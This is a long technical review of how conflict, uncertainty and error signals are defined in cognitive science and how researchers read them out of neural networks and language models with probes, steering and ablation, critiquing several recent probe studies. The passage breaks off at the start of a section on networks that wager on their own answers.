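# Reading out conflict and uncertainty signals from trained neural networks

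## Monitoring, control, and what conflict, uncertainty and error signals are

An artificial neural network is a program made of many simple numerical units joined by adjustable connections. Training sets the strengths of those connections from examples, so nobody writes down the steps the network follows to answer a question. Researchers can still record the activity of every unit while the network runs, and they have found values in it that vary with the state of the network's own processing. Some rise when two answers compete, some when the network has little information to work with, and some when a step in a calculation is wrong. Such values are monitoring signals. A control process is the computation that changes behaviour in response to such a state, for example by declining to answer, checking again or suppressing one of the competing answers.

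A dependable monitoring signal could be used to warn a user that an answer is a guess, or to let a second program pass hard questions to a person. But the same training produces both the signal and whatever responds to it, and nobody designs either, so it is unclear whether anyone can tell the two apart. Psychologists faced an earlier version of this problem when studying people, and most of the vocabulary comes from them.

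### Monitoring and control

Nelson and Narens (1990), in *Metamemory*, divided cognition into an object level, which does the remembering or reasoning, and a meta level, which contains a model of what the object level is doing. They defined monitoring as the flow of information from the object level to the meta level, and control as the flow in the other direction, through which the meta level starts, continues or stops a process, or changes how it works. They compared this to a telephone handset, where listening is monitoring and speaking is control.

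A system can't find out whether its commands are needed just by issuing them, much as speaking into a telephone handset brings in no information from the other end. It needs a further component for monitoring, which Nelson and Narens describe as "logically (even if not always psychologically) independent" of control. Their diagrams include a mechanism that gives orders without getting feedback and another that has information about a system but no power over it.

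In a psychology experiment that Nelson and Narens describe, college students studied a list at their own pace, with instructions to stay on each item until they were sure they would recall it. They later recalled 49 percent of the items. The students may have misjudged how well they had learned the items, which would be a failure of monitoring, or they may have judged correctly and stopped anyway, which would be a failure of control. Study times and test scores are consistent with both explanations, and only a separate measurement of the students' judgement could distinguish them.

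Even a separate judgement does not guarantee a meta level. Fleming, Dolan and Frith (2012), in *Metacognition*, consider someone who reports whether a faint stimulus was present and then rates their confidence in that report. The rating is a judgement about a judgement, but the person could produce it from information about the stimulus alone, without internally representing that they had made a decision. They argue that whether a given case involves such a representation is an empirical question.

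### Three states that a signal might track

Conflict is simultaneous support for incompatible answers or sources of information. For example, people who talk while writing a text message sometimes say a word they meant to type (Badre, *Cognitive Control*, 2024). Conflict can arise in a language model when a user supplies a passage that places the Eiffel Tower in Rome and then asks where the tower is. The passage strongly supports "Rome", and the model's training strongly supports "Paris".

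Uncertainty is a lack of support for any one answer. Its complement is confidence, an estimate of how likely the chosen answer is to be correct. When a user asks a language model for the birth date of an obscure eighteenth-century clergyman, the model's probability spreads thinly over hundreds of dates. Being unable to produce an answer is not quite the same as being uncertain, though. Fleming and colleagues mention the tip-of-the-tongue state, in which a person trying to recall Elton John's real name feels strongly that they know it but cannot produce it.

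An error signal marks a step, answer or prediction as wrong. A typist often notices a slip as the finger comes down on the wrong key. If a language model writes "7 × 8 = 54" during a long calculation, its activity afterwards may or may not differ from its activity after a correct line.

These states overlap, so referring loosely to a model's "doubt" causes confusion. Conflict and uncertainty both lower confidence, so a single confidence score cannot distinguish them. But they call for different responses: conflict calls for weighing two sources against each other, and uncertainty for looking something up or abstaining. Error depends on a standard outside the network, so a model that has absorbed a popular misconception can be wrong without any conflict or uncertainty. People have the same weakness. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Metacognition* explains that ease of processing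 often accompanies being right, but in hurried reasoning it creates an illusion of correctness.

### The conflict-monitoring theory

*Conflict Monitoring and Cognitive Control* (Botvinick, Braver and colleagues, 2001) gives the most influential account of how a monitor could drive control. Earlier theories described what control does but not how the brain detects that it is needed, which left control as a homunculus, a little person in the head who "just knows" when to intervene. Botvinick and colleagues proposed that one part of the system measures conflict and passes the result to the control centres, which then adjust how strongly they influence processing. They placed this monitor in the anterior cingulate cortex, on the inner surface of the frontal lobe.

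Their standard example is the Stroop task, in which people name the ink colour of a printed colour word. Naming is slow when the word "red" appears in green ink, because reading is so automatic that both responses become active. To put a number on this, Botvinick and colleagues borrowed a quantity called Hopfield energy from the theory of neural networks. For a set of competing responses it is

conflict = −Σ aᵢ aⱼ wᵢⱼ

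where aᵢ and aⱼ are the activations of two responses, wᵢⱼ is the weight of the connection between them, and the sum runs over every pair (counted once here). Incompatible responses inhibit each other, so the weight is negative and the minus sign makes the total positive. With inhibition of strength 1, the weight is −1 and the conflict between two responses is simply the product of their activations.

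| Activations | Conflict |
|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.3 and 0.3 | 0.09 |
| ten responses at 0.1 each | 0.45 |

The first three rows give the scores one would want. In the fourth, two exactly matched responses at 0.3 get the same score as a lopsided pair at 0.9 and 0.1, a flaw that *A Comprehension- or a Production-Based Monitor?* points out. This cannot happen when two activations must add up to 1, as the probabilities of a two-way choice do. But probabilities bring a different problem. In the last row, ten equally weak answers, a case of uncertainty, score higher than a clean conflict between two strong ones.

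Botvinick and colleagues took three published network models, left their parameters unchanged, and added to each a single unit whose activity equals the current conflict among the responses. In the Stroop model, the unit was most active when word and ink disagreed. In a model of reading, a complete word caused a small, brief rise in conflict, whereas the first two letters alone caused a large and lasting one, since "FI" activates FISH, FIND, FINE and FIRE together. The third model dealt with the mistakes people make under time pressure, when they often respond before they have finished analysing what they see. The analysis continues, and the correct response becomes active while the wrong one is still under way. On this account, an error is a kind of conflict, which explains the error-related negativity, an electrical potential over the frontal scalp that peaks within about a tenth of a second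 of the start of a wrong response.

The Stroop model also predicts that conflict should be greatest when control is weak, because weakening the unit that directs attention to ink colour increases conflict. Botvinick and colleagues cite a brain-imaging study that varied how often mismatched words appeared from block to block. People relax their attention when mismatches are rare and, as predicted, the anterior cingulate responded more to mismatches in blocks where they were rare.

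In a second set of simulations, they made high conflict on earlier trials strengthen control on later ones. Blais, Robidoux and colleagues (2007), in *Item-Specific Adaptation and the Conflict-Monitoring Hypothesis*, showed that the Stroop version fails to reproduce an effect in which interference depends on how often a particular word has appeared in a matching colour. A monitor that only turns general attention up or down cannot treat one word differently from another. Rose, Alashwal and colleagues (2023), in *A neural network model of mathematics anxiety*, also note that learning and memory biases may explain some of the behaviour that the theory attributes to conflict monitoring. The design is still used, for instance in the simulations in *Error‐Related Brain Activity Indicates Immediate Auto‐Cancellation of Action Slips*, where conflict feeds a monitoring unit connected to an attention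 layer.

In all of these models, the monitor is a component that the modelers added. Rose and colleagues could leave their conflict unit running and switch off its effect on attention because they knew which connection to cut. A conflict score can be computed without such a component. Princeton University's *Conflict Monitoring and Cognitive Control (Botvinick et al., 2001)*, an online reimplementation of the Stroop model, lists input, hidden, task and response layers but no conflict unit; the script computes conflict from the output of the response layer. An observer can do the same calculation for any network whose outputs are visible, including a language model, even if nothing in the network responds to the result. Computing a conflict score from a network's outputs therefore does not show that the network represents conflict, let alone that it uses it.

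### First-order and second-order confidence

The same issue arises for confidence, and Fleming and Daw (2017), in *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making*, state precisely what a separate evaluation would add. They consider a person who must say whether a pattern of dots is moving left or right. The person chooses using a noisy internal sample of evidence, which is positive for right and negative for left. The person's confidence is the probability that the choice was correct, given whatever internal evidence is available for judging it.

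A first-order model uses the same sample to choose an answer and to compute confidence in it. Suppose the dots move left but the sample is +0.05, which slightly favours "right", so the person answers "right". If the true signal is +1 or −1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 1, Bayes' rule puts the probability of "right" at 0.525. Confidence is low but still above 0.5, because the person would have answered "left" if the evidence had favoured "left". First-order confidence in a two-way choice can never fall below 0.5, so a purely first-order system can be unsure of its answer but can never conclude that the answer was probably wrong.

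More evidence after the choice removes that limit. If a second, independent sample is −1.5, the probability that "right" was correct drops to about 0.05, and the person can recognise a mistake. Fleming and Daw call this the postdecisional model.

In Fleming and Daw's second-order model, decision and confidence depend on two different samples, which may be correlated and may differ in how noisy they are. The evaluator cannot directly access the evidence behind the choice and has to infer it, much as one person would judge another's answer. The choice itself therefore becomes evidence. When the evaluator's own sample is completely neutral, first-order confidence would be 0.5, but in one of their simulations second-order confidence is around 0.7, because the evaluator takes into account that the decider is usually right. Error detection is best when the confidence sample is precise. It disappears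 as the two samples become identical, at which point the model reduces to the first-order one.

People's confidence typically rises with the strength of the stimulus when they are right and falls with it when they are wrong. Fleming and Daw show that all three models produce this pattern, even the one with no separate evaluation, so it is not evidence of a separate evaluation and cannot distinguish the models. A better test is whether choosing changes confidence. Fleming and Daw predicted that ratings given after a decision would separate right answers from wrong ones better than ratings given beforehand, and then came across a published experiment with anagrams that had found this effect.

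The distinction applies fairly directly to language models. The probability a model assigns to its top answer is first-order confidence, because the answer is selected using the same probabilities. No alternative has a higher probability, so this measure cannot be used to detect that another answer was better. But a model also reads its own output as it continues to write, which makes postdecisional processing possible. Whether trained models use this opportunity has to be tested.

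Fleming and Daw also offer a way to connect confidence with conflict. In their account, error detection depends on disagreement between two streams of evidence, but the system uses that disagreement to estimate the probability of a mistake and does not output the conflict itself as a signal.

### The dispute over the brain

Neuroscientists have disagreed for more than two decades about whether the medial frontal cortex, which includes the anterior cingulate, carries a dedicated conflict signal. Their dispute is useful to anyone looking for such a signal in an artificial network, because the same confounds occur there.

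Response time is the most obvious confound, because difficult trials take longer and a region that merely stays active until the person responds will show more total activity on them. *A thin line between conflict and reaction time effects* (Beldzik and Ullsperger, 2024) describes an earlier study that compared easy and conflicting trials of equal duration and found that the difference in the anterior midcingulate cortex vanished. In the paper's own experiment, 35 participants with usable data performed the Stroop task and a related one while researchers recorded their brain waves and blood flow simultaneously. The pre-supplementary motor area, a neighbouring region, responded strongly to conflict even after the analysis accounted for response time. Midfrontal theta waves, a widely used marker of conflict, gave partly null results. The anterior midcingulate seemed to play a part in preparing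 for expected conflict. Conflict therefore appears to have an effect beyond duration, but not in every region where textbooks had located it.

*Functional architecture of executive control and associated event-related potentials in macaques* (Sajad, Errington and Schall, 2022) reports recordings from 575 single neurons in a medial frontal area of two monkeys, which had to look towards a target unless a stop signal appeared. Of these neurons, 75 became briefly more active when a monkey succeeded in stopping. A conflict measure based on the joint activation of "go" and "stop" predicted the size of this response best, but measures of elapsed time and surprise came close, so the researchers did not rule them out. In 71 of the 75 neurons, the response began too late to help cancel the movement. It could still help adjust later behaviour, although few of the neurons' activity varied with response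 time.

Sajad and colleagues also found that 65 of the 75 neurons did not respond when stopping failed, which is some evidence against the idea that errors are a form of conflict. The human evidence is mixed too. Botvinick and colleagues cite recordings of muscle activity in which the wrong response and its correction overlapped at the moment of the error-related negativity, while *A Comprehension- or a Production-Based Monitor?* describes a later dataset without this overlap.

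Sajad and colleagues report that 57 percent of the 75 neurons that signaled conflict also carried other signals, such as whether a trial had brought a reward. That is about the share one would expect from how common those other signals were among all the recorded neurons. A region might also have no separate conflict signal and instead process the relevant features of a task more intensely when the task is hard. Measuring total activity could not distinguish this from a separate conflict signal.

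Conflict may not look the same in every task. Botvinick and colleagues argue for a general conflict monitor on the grounds that the anterior cingulate becomes active in tasks with little else in common, such as naming ink colours, thinking of a verb to go with a noun, and lifting a finger chosen at random. Brain imaging of this sort shows activity in the same region each time, but it does not show whether the neurons there respond in the same way in every task, as they would have to for a single readout to work for all of them.

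### Transformers, and why none of their parts is labelled "monitor"

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer divides text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of often thousands of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update to the vector at every token position and adds it to that vector. The running total at a position is called the residual stream. Within a layer, attention brings in information from other positions (in most language models, only earlier ones), and a small feed-forward network transforms each position separately.

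After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into one score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to 1. For example, if there were only two tokens, with logits of 2 and 0, their probabilities would be about 0.88 and 0.12. The program uses these probabilities to pick a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Vision-language models work in much the same way, but they process vectors derived from an image along with those derived from text. Some experiments instead use small recurrent networks, which carry a single internal state from one time step to the next.

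Researchers often look for a monitoring signal along a direction, which is a fixed vector in the space of possible activations. Projecting the network's activity onto the direction gives one number. For example, if the activity is (2, 1, 0) and the direction is (0.6, 0.8, 0), the projection is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 + 0 × 0 = 2.0. A direction can combine the activity of thousands of units, so the number may be meaningful even when no single unit's activity is.

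Nothing in the transformer architecture corresponds to the conflict unit of 2001. Developers train a transformer end to end, adjusting the weights in all layers at once to make the token that actually came next more probable. Later rounds may reward whole answers, again by adjusting weights throughout the network. These objectives score outputs and do not require any internal quantity to represent conflict, uncertainty or error. Training may produce an estimate of the model's own ignorance if that helps it predict text or earn reward, but the estimate can be in any layer, spread over many units and mixed with other information.

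The residual stream also blurs the boundary between Nelson and Narens's two levels. Suppose that a direction becomes active whenever a model lacks an answer, and that it also raises the logits of the words "I don't know". This direction would serve as monitoring, because later layers can use it as information about the state of processing, and as control, because it pushes the output towards a refusal. Researchers who find such a direction therefore still need to establish whether behaviour depends on it, and whether they can alter the signal and the response to it separately.

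## How an internal signal is read out and tested

A language model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per layer produces about 130,000 residual-stream values for every token. A readout turns some of those values into a usable quantity, such as an estimate of how likely the answer is to be wrong. Researchers first have to choose a layer and a token position to record from, and a poor choice can hide the signal. *Learning Uncertainty from Sequential Internal Dispersion in Large Language Models* (Srey, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that writes "Praia is a city in Portugal, not a country" (Praia is the capital of Cape Verde). One of the paper's measures of the model's activity spikes at "Portugal", and an average over the whole sentence would hide the spike.

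### Five readouts

In these formulas, h is the activity vector at the chosen layer and position, and p is the model's output probability for a token.

| Readout | Input | Formula | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | Output probabilities | H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ | One number, which is 0 when a single token has all the probability |
| Difference in means | Activity from two labelled groups, with averages μ₁ and μ₀ | v = μ₁ − μ₀; score = v · h | A direction, and a score for each new case |
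| Logistic probe | Activity from two labelled groups | P = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b)) | A probability for each new case |
| Logit lens | Activity from a middle layer | softmax(U h + c), where U and c are the model's own output weights | A probability for every token in the vocabulary |
| Sparse autoencoder | Activity from one layer | f = ReLU(E h + e); h ≈ D f + d | A few active features out of many thousands |

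Entropy needs no labels and no access to the network's interior. With natural logarithms, an even split between two tokens has an entropy of 0.69, but so does a distribution with 90 percent on one token and the other 10 percent spread evenly over 40 alternatives. Entropy therefore cannot distinguish a close contest from a clear favourite with many unlikely alternatives. It also rises when a model has settled on an answer but could phrase it in several ways, and it stays low when the model makes a confident mistake. In tests by Srey and colleagues on the small model Llama-3.2-3B, entropy detected wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.80 on trivia questions and 0.48, no better than guessing, on MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions.

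To compute a difference in means, researchers might, for example, average the activity over wrongly answered questions and subtract the average over correctly answered ones. The resulting vector includes every consistent difference between the groups, including differences in topic or length. The method also does not correct for noise that several units share. Suppose one unit carries an error signal plus noise, and a second unit carries the same noise alone. The signal is 1 for wrong answers and 0 for right ones, and the noise has a standard deviation of 3. The groups differ on average only in the first unit, so the difference in means is (1, 0), and scoring answers along it gives an AUROC of just 0.59.

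A logistic probe can do better. Training adjusts its weights w and offset b to give high probabilities to one group and low probabilities to the other. A weighted sum of 1.1, for example, becomes a probability of 0.75. In the two-unit example, the probe can learn the weights (1, −1), which cancel the noise and separate the groups perfectly. The second unit gets as much weight as the first, although it carries no information about errors. A large probe weight is therefore poor evidence that a unit carries the signal, and adding (1, −1) to the network's activity would disturb the second unit, which may serve some other purpose. This is one reason researchers measure the angle between directions that detect a state and directions that change behaviour.

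The logit lens applies the model's final step to a middle layer, as if that layer were the last one. In the Eiffel Tower example, the lens might show both "Rome" and "Paris" with substantial probability in the middle layers before one becomes dominant, which would show the conflict directly. However, training fitted the output weights to the final layer, and earlier layers may hold the same information in a different form. If they do, the lens shows nonsense, so the absence of "Paris" from its list proves little. The lens also works only for states that correspond to a token.

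A sparse autoencoder learns directions without labels. Training rewards it for reconstructing h accurately and penalises it for using many features at once. A transcoder has the same structure, but it takes the input of a feed-forward network and predicts that network's output, so its features describe a step of computation. Researchers usually name a feature by reading the passages that activate it most, but a feature they call "unknown person" may actually respond to unusual spellings. Reconstruction error is also a poor guide to a signal's importance, because leaving out a signal that accounts for 0.1 percent of the variation in a layer adds only that much to the error. Autoencoders do seem to lose some of the information in such signals in practice. Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability in Transformers*, trained a probe on the smallest version of GPT-2 and found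 that its direction was almost exactly at right angles to the direction in which activity varied most. Autoencoders partly obscured the signal.

### Why many directions separate the same two classes

Researchers often have fewer labelled examples than the network has dimensions. With 800 answers and 4,096 dimensions, some linear probe will almost always fit the labels perfectly, even if the labels are random. Two probes can also give the same score to every training example and still be at right angles to each other. To see this, let w be a direction that gives the desired score on all 800 answers. The answers span at most 800 dimensions, so at least 3,296 dimensions are orthogonal to all of them. If u is a vector from those dimensions with the same length as w, then w + u and w − u both give the same 800 scores as w. They are at right angles because (w + u) · (w − u) = |w|² − |u|² = 0.

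Collecting more examples removes this freedom, but a network can also carry the same information in many separate groups of units. Suppose an error shifts the activation of each of 1,000 units by a tenth of that unit's standard deviation, with independent noise in each. Summing the first 500 activations detects the error with an AUROC of 0.94, and so does summing the last 500. The network's later layers might use either group, both or neither.

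Retraining a probe does not show which direction the network uses. Carmichael trained 20 probes on the same GPT-2 activity from different random starting weights, and their scores had an average correlation of 0.993. This agreement shows that the training procedure is stable, but because all 20 probes used the same data and procedure, it does not rule out other directions in the network that would work as well.

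### What interventions can establish

To find out what a network uses, researchers change its activity while it runs. In steering, they replace the activation h with h + αv, where v is the direction of interest and α sets the strength. If this makes a model abstain on questions it normally answers, adding the vector is sufficient to cause abstention. The model's ordinary abstentions may still have a different cause, because a large α can produce activity that never occurs in normal use. The direction may also raise the logits of "I don't know" directly, without acting through anything like an estimate of ignorance. Researchers can check for this direct effect by multiplying v by the output weights.

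A strong enough push in any direction will disrupt a network, so a steering study should repeat the experiment with pushes of equal size in random directions. In 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between a random direction and the signal direction v is typically about 1/64, so a random push leaves the signal nearly unchanged. This comparison is somewhat lenient because real activity tends to be concentrated in a smaller set of directions, and a push outside them may have little effect on the network. A stricter test uses the difference between the activity on two unrelated prompts, scaled to the same size.

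Researchers ablate a direction v of length 1 by subtracting the part of h that lies along it: h − (h · v)v. For the activity (2, 1, 0) and direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) used earlier, the result is (0.8, −0.6, 0), which has a projection of zero. If the model then stops abstaining on obscure questions but otherwise performs as before, its abstention depended on that direction. But zero can be an abnormal value. If the projection normally ranges from 4 to 6, setting it to its average of 5 is safer. A null result is ambiguous because the network may carry a second copy of the signal elsewhere.

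In activation patching, researchers run the model on two prompts and copy part of the activity from one run into the other. For example, one prompt might ask about a famous athlete and the other about an invented one. Suppose the logit of the model's answer minus the logit of a refusal is 4 for the famous athlete and −1 for the invented one. If copying the activity at one layer from the famous run into the invented run raises this value to 2, the patch has restored 3 of the 5 points, or 60 percent. This locates the information that causes the difference but does not identify it, because the copied vector contains the athlete's sport and nationality along with any signal of familiarity. Researchers can narrow the patch to a single direction by copying only the projection onto it.

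Mediation analysis measures how much of an effect passes through a given signal. Suppose a model abstains on 10 percent of easy questions and 50 percent of hard ones, a difference of 40 points. Researchers run the easy questions with the signal set to its hard-question value, and abstention rises to 34 percent, so 24 points pass through the signal. They then run the hard questions with the signal set to its easy-question value, and the model abstains on 26 percent. That is 16 points above the original 10 percent, so 16 points pass through other routes. The two parts add up to 40 only because the signal in this example has the same effect on easy and hard questions.

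Researchers have applied mediation analysis to abstention in language models. It can measure how much of an effect passes through an internal signal, but only if the intervention changes that signal and nothing else. Some studies estimate mediation from recorded activity alone, without intervening, so a hidden common cause can look like mediation. For example, if rare words in a question both raise the signal and trigger refusals, the signal will appear to cause refusals even if it has no effect on them.

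### Three tests and their controls

A signal is readable if researchers can decode it from the network's activity. The main danger is that the readout detects something else correlated with the signal. For example, suppose a model gets 80 percent of chemistry questions and 20 percent of history questions wrong on a test with equal numbers of each. A probe that detects only whether a question is about chemistry will have an AUROC of 0.80 for errors across the whole test, but 0.5 within either subject. A sound study therefore tests the probe on types of question that it was not trained on, and compares right and wrong answers to questions of matched difficulty, or ideally from different attempts at the same question. It also controls for output confidence, since a probe that only recovers the model's top probability adds no information beyond the output.

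A network uses a signal if its behaviour depends on that signal. Steering alone is weak evidence of this, for the reasons above; ablation and single-direction patching are better. The intervention must change behaviour more than the same intervention on random directions of equal size, and its effect should be specific. If removing an "uncertainty" direction makes a model abstain less but also ruins its arithmetic, the experiment may have shown only that damaged networks behave differently. Matching questions for difficulty is important here too, because an intervention that appears to act on uncertainty may instead act on whatever makes the questions hard.

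The third test asks whether signal and policy are separately changeable, meaning that researchers can alter each while the other stays fixed. A simple policy shows why behaviour alone cannot answer this. Let c be the model's internal confidence and t the threshold below which it tends to abstain, with

P(abstain) = 1 / (1 + e^−10(t − c))

With confidence c = 0.6 and threshold t = 0.5, the model abstains 27 percent of the time. Lowering its confidence to 0.4 raises that to 73 percent, and so does raising its threshold to 0.7. The abstention rate alone therefore can't show which of the two changed, the same ambiguity that Nelson and Narens found in students who stopped studying too early.

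Two experiments can separate the signal from the model's policy for abstaining. In the first, researchers change the signal and check whether the model still abstains at the same rate at each level of confidence. In the second, they change the policy, perhaps by telling the model that wrong answers carry a heavy penalty, and check whether the signal stays the same on the same questions. Both experiments need questions of matched difficulty, and the first also needs random directions of equal size as a control.

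Researchers who intervene on a signal also need a way to measure it that does not depend on the intervention. If they steer along a probe's own direction, the probe's score rises by arithmetic, regardless of how the network responds. A probe at a later layer has a similar problem, because the residual stream carries the added vector forward. A better check is to measure a second behaviour that should depend on the same signal, such as the model's stated confidence.

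### How much of a probe's score is output confidence

Carmichael's study measures what the confidence control removes. It uses the model's loss on each token of Wikipedia text, which is high when the model gave a low probability to the token that actually came next. A regression first predicts the loss from the model's top output probability and the length of its activity vector. A linear probe on a middle layer then learns to tell whether the actual loss is above or below that prediction. Finally, Carmichael computes a partial correlation between the probe's score and the loss, which is the correlation that remains after removing whatever the two controls can predict. For a single control z, the formula is

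r(xy given z) = (r(xy) − r(xz) r(yz)) / √((1 − r(xz)²)(1 − r(yz)²))

If a probe's score x has a correlation of 0.55 with the loss y, and both have a correlation of 0.6 with confidence z (ignoring the sign, which is the same for both), the partial correlation between x and y controlling for z is (0.55 − 0.36) / 0.64, or about 0.30.

With the controls, the correlation on the smallest GPT-2 fell 49 percent, from 0.549 to 0.282. Across 13 models from six families, the controls accounted for an average of 57.7 percent of the raw signal; a later version of the paper gives 60.3 percent across 14 models. The remainder does not appear to be an artifact of the method, because probes that Carmichael trained on shuffled labels scored about 0.01. Stronger controls shrink it further, however. Adding output entropy reduced the GPT-2 correlation to 0.196, and giving a small network access to the whole final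 layer removed about half of the signal at the best layer.

The part of a probe's predictive power that output confidence explains may still reflect a real internal signal. If an internal uncertainty signal causes the model to spread its output probabilities more thinly, the signal and output confidence will be correlated, and subtracting confidence would remove a signal that the network uses. Controlling for confidence shows whether a probe adds information beyond the output, which matters to someone building a monitor, but it cannot show whether the network has a monitoring signal of its own.

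Dakhmouche, Letellier and Gorji (2025), in *Can Linear Probes Measure LLM Uncertainty?*, give an independent reason to include this baseline. They used either the top output probability or a linear readout of the activity at the answer token to predict whether four models would answer MMLU questions correctly.

| Model | AUROC, top output probability | AUROC, linear readout |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.809 | 0.811 |
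| Qwen3-8B | 0.650 | 0.829 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.791 | 0.795 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 0.743 | 0.769 |

The AUROC of 0.81 on Llama is less impressive next to the baseline in the first column, but on Qwen the readout adds a great deal. The baseline also depends on how researchers set it up, and a weak one makes a probe look better than it is. Srey and colleagues report an AUROC of only 0.50 for the top probability on the same Llama model and benchmark, though prompts and scoring differ between the two papers.

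Carmichael also claims that a model's architecture and training recipe determine whether any signal survives the controls. The main evidence comes from Pythia, a family of models trained on the same text in nearly the same way. The two sizes with 24 layers and 16 attention heads, plus a retrained version of one of them, had partial correlations of 0.100 to 0.106. The other six sizes had partial correlations between 0.21 and 0.38, including one whose parameter count lies between those of the two low ones. Early in training, a 1-billion-parameter model and a 1.4-billion-parameter model both had a signal of about 0.3, and both lost it midway. The smaller model's signal recovered to 0.246, while the larger model's ended at 0.106, even though the larger model predicted text better.

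The training recipe also seems to matter. Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B have the same number of layers and heads and the same vector length, yet they scored 0.313 and 0.093.

This part of the paper deserves more caution than the part on controls. The paper is a preprint by one independent researcher, and some figures changed between versions. In one version, a random, untrained probe scored 0.213 on Gemma 3 1B, almost as high as the trained probe's 0.216, while another version lists the untrained score as −0.004. The public record of an April 2026 version of *Architecture Determines Observability in Transformers* carries a warning that the results may be incomplete or incorrect. Carmichael has released the code, so others can check the work.

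The evidence on architecture is also weak. In Pythia, no other size has 24 layers or 16 heads, so the comparison cannot show whether the number of layers or the number of heads matters, or whether either does. The significance test measures how often a random choice of two sizes out of eight would produce so large a gap. There are 28 such choices, so the reported p-value of 0.036 is the lowest the test can give. Carmichael also picked out the two sizes after seeing the results. A low score doesn't prove that the signal is absent. On Qwen 2.5 7B, a probe trained on Wikipedia scored 0.255, but one trained on ordinary web text scored −0.029.

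The practical benefit is small so far. Carmichael let a probe and a confidence monitor each flag 20 percent of tokens and counted the errors that only the probe caught. On GPT-2, the probe alone caught 14.9 percent of all errors, while random flagging would have caught 13.0 percent. On Llama 3.1 8B, whose signal had supposedly collapsed, the probe alone still caught 12.0 percent. The probe also caught between 10.9 and 13.4 percent of errors in seven of nine question-answering tests, but Carmichael did not compute the random rate for those. On fluent falsehoods, the probe's AUROC was between 0.50 and 0.57.

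The recommendation to subtract output confidence does not depend on any of this, and Dakhmouche and colleagues' results support that recommendation. The claim about architecture is a hypothesis worth testing by comparing models that differ in one respect at a time.

### Which probes transfer to new questions

Most papers on uncertainty probes change several things at once, such as the features, the prompts and the way of labelling answers, so it is hard to tell which change produced an improvement. In *From Signals to Transfer*, Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026) varied them one at a time. They compared 19 kinds of features on five language models and seven datasets of trivia, yes/no and multiple-choice questions.

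When training and test questions came from the same dataset, simple linear probes on raw activity and probes on attention patterns were both hard to outperform. One such pattern is the share of attention a model gives to the question compared with its own answer. More complex probes helped mainly when the features were weak, and they generally made transfer worse. Between 128 and 256 labelled answers were enough to train a useful probe.

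Performance dropped on other datasets and dropped further on other types of question. The raw features lost much of their advantage. Performance dropped less with features that compress the activity into a few numbers, such as the highest output probabilities and measures of how much the activity vector changes direction from layer to layer. As in the chemistry problem, a probe with thousands of inputs has more ways to learn what a particular dataset's questions look like. A high score on questions like those in the training data is therefore weak evidence that a probe has found a general uncertainty signal.

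Asking the model for a one-sentence explanation usually made errors harder to detect than asking for the answer alone, although accuracy did not fall. Probes also did better when another language model judged which training answers were correct than when the labels came from word overlap with a reference answer. Word overlap marks a correct paraphrase as wrong, so a probe trained on these labels partly learns to predict wording.

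In a harder test, the same researchers trained probes on the short questions and applied them to individual claims in long passages about people, cities, films and other subjects. The probes retained some ability to detect false claims. On Qwen3-8B they were among the best methods on average, but on the Gemma and Llama models, methods that need no training were often as good or better, and some combinations of feature and subject gave results close to chance.

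The researchers also passed the claims through a different model and probed that model's activity. They conclude that the detector need not share the generator's architecture. This helps anyone who wants to check a model without access to its internal activity, but it makes monitoring signals harder to identify. If a probe can detect a doubtful claim from a second model's activity, it may be responding to the claim itself, so its success is weak evidence that the first model represented any uncertainty while writing the claim. Comparing the two models' activity on the same claims would be a useful control for studies of self-monitoring.

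### Finding questions on which a strong model is uncertain

A probe can only learn to recognise uncertainty from examples of it, and these are becoming scarce. Strong models answer most existing test questions correctly, and they may have seen many of them in training. Writing harder questions is expensive and helps only temporarily. Hager, Zeng and Andrews (2026) note in *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* that accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, rose from below 10 percent to over 60 percent within a year of its release.

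Researchers deliberately weakened a model in two ways. Dropout randomly switches off part of the activity in the attention layers, while unlearning adjusts the weights to increase the model's loss on chosen questions. In both cases, they trained a probe on the weakened model's activity as it answered 1,000 easy questions, then applied the probe to the original model on hard ones. They weakened the model by the amount that gave the widest spread of predictions on easy questions, so they needed no hard questions to train the probe or choose the setting.

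The main measure was the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one), so lower is better. Dropout improved the score in 11 of 12 comparisons, and unlearning improved it in 10. The largest gain was for Llama-3.1-8B on GPQA, a set of science questions written by experts, where the model got only 25 percent right. A probe that read the model's activity before it answered had a Brier score of 0.719 after ordinary training and 0.267 after training with dropout.

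Most of this gain came from lower confidence overall. AUROC, which depends only on how a probe ranks the answers, fell in 6 of the 12 comparisons with dropout and in 8 with unlearning. Predicting 25 percent for every GPQA question, which is roughly Llama's accuracy, would give a Brier score of about 0.19, better than any of the probes. On grade-school science questions, which all three models answered correctly more than 90 percent of the time, dropout made the Brier score worse in 5 of 6 cases because the probes' confidence had become too low.

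Hager and colleagues take the improved calibration as a sign that artificial uncertainty resembles real uncertainty. The AUROC results make that doubtful, since a probe that had learned to recognise real uncertainty should also get better at ranking right answers above wrong ones. Hager and colleagues also report that the source of the uncertainty matters. Probes trained on questions that nobody could answer, because they were ambiguous or lacked information, did not improve on questions that the model merely failed to answer.

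## Small trained networks with and without a separate monitor

In a network with a few dozen units, researchers can often follow the connections directly instead of using a probe to infer a signal. Psychologists and neuroscientists have trained such networks on tasks that let a person or animal bet on an answer or decline to give one. The designers added a separate monitor to some of these networks, but others behave just as cautiously without one.

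### A second network that bets on the first

In post-decision wagering, a participant answers a question and then bets high or low that the answer was right. Someone who answers well but bets badly seems to have knowledge they aren't aware of. An earlier experiment found this pattern in GY, a patient with blindsight, who can locate faint stimuli in part of his visual field without being aware of seeing them. Pasquali, Timmermans and Cleeremans (2010), in *Know thyself*, modelled the experiment with pairs of networks, one to do the task and one to bet on its answers.

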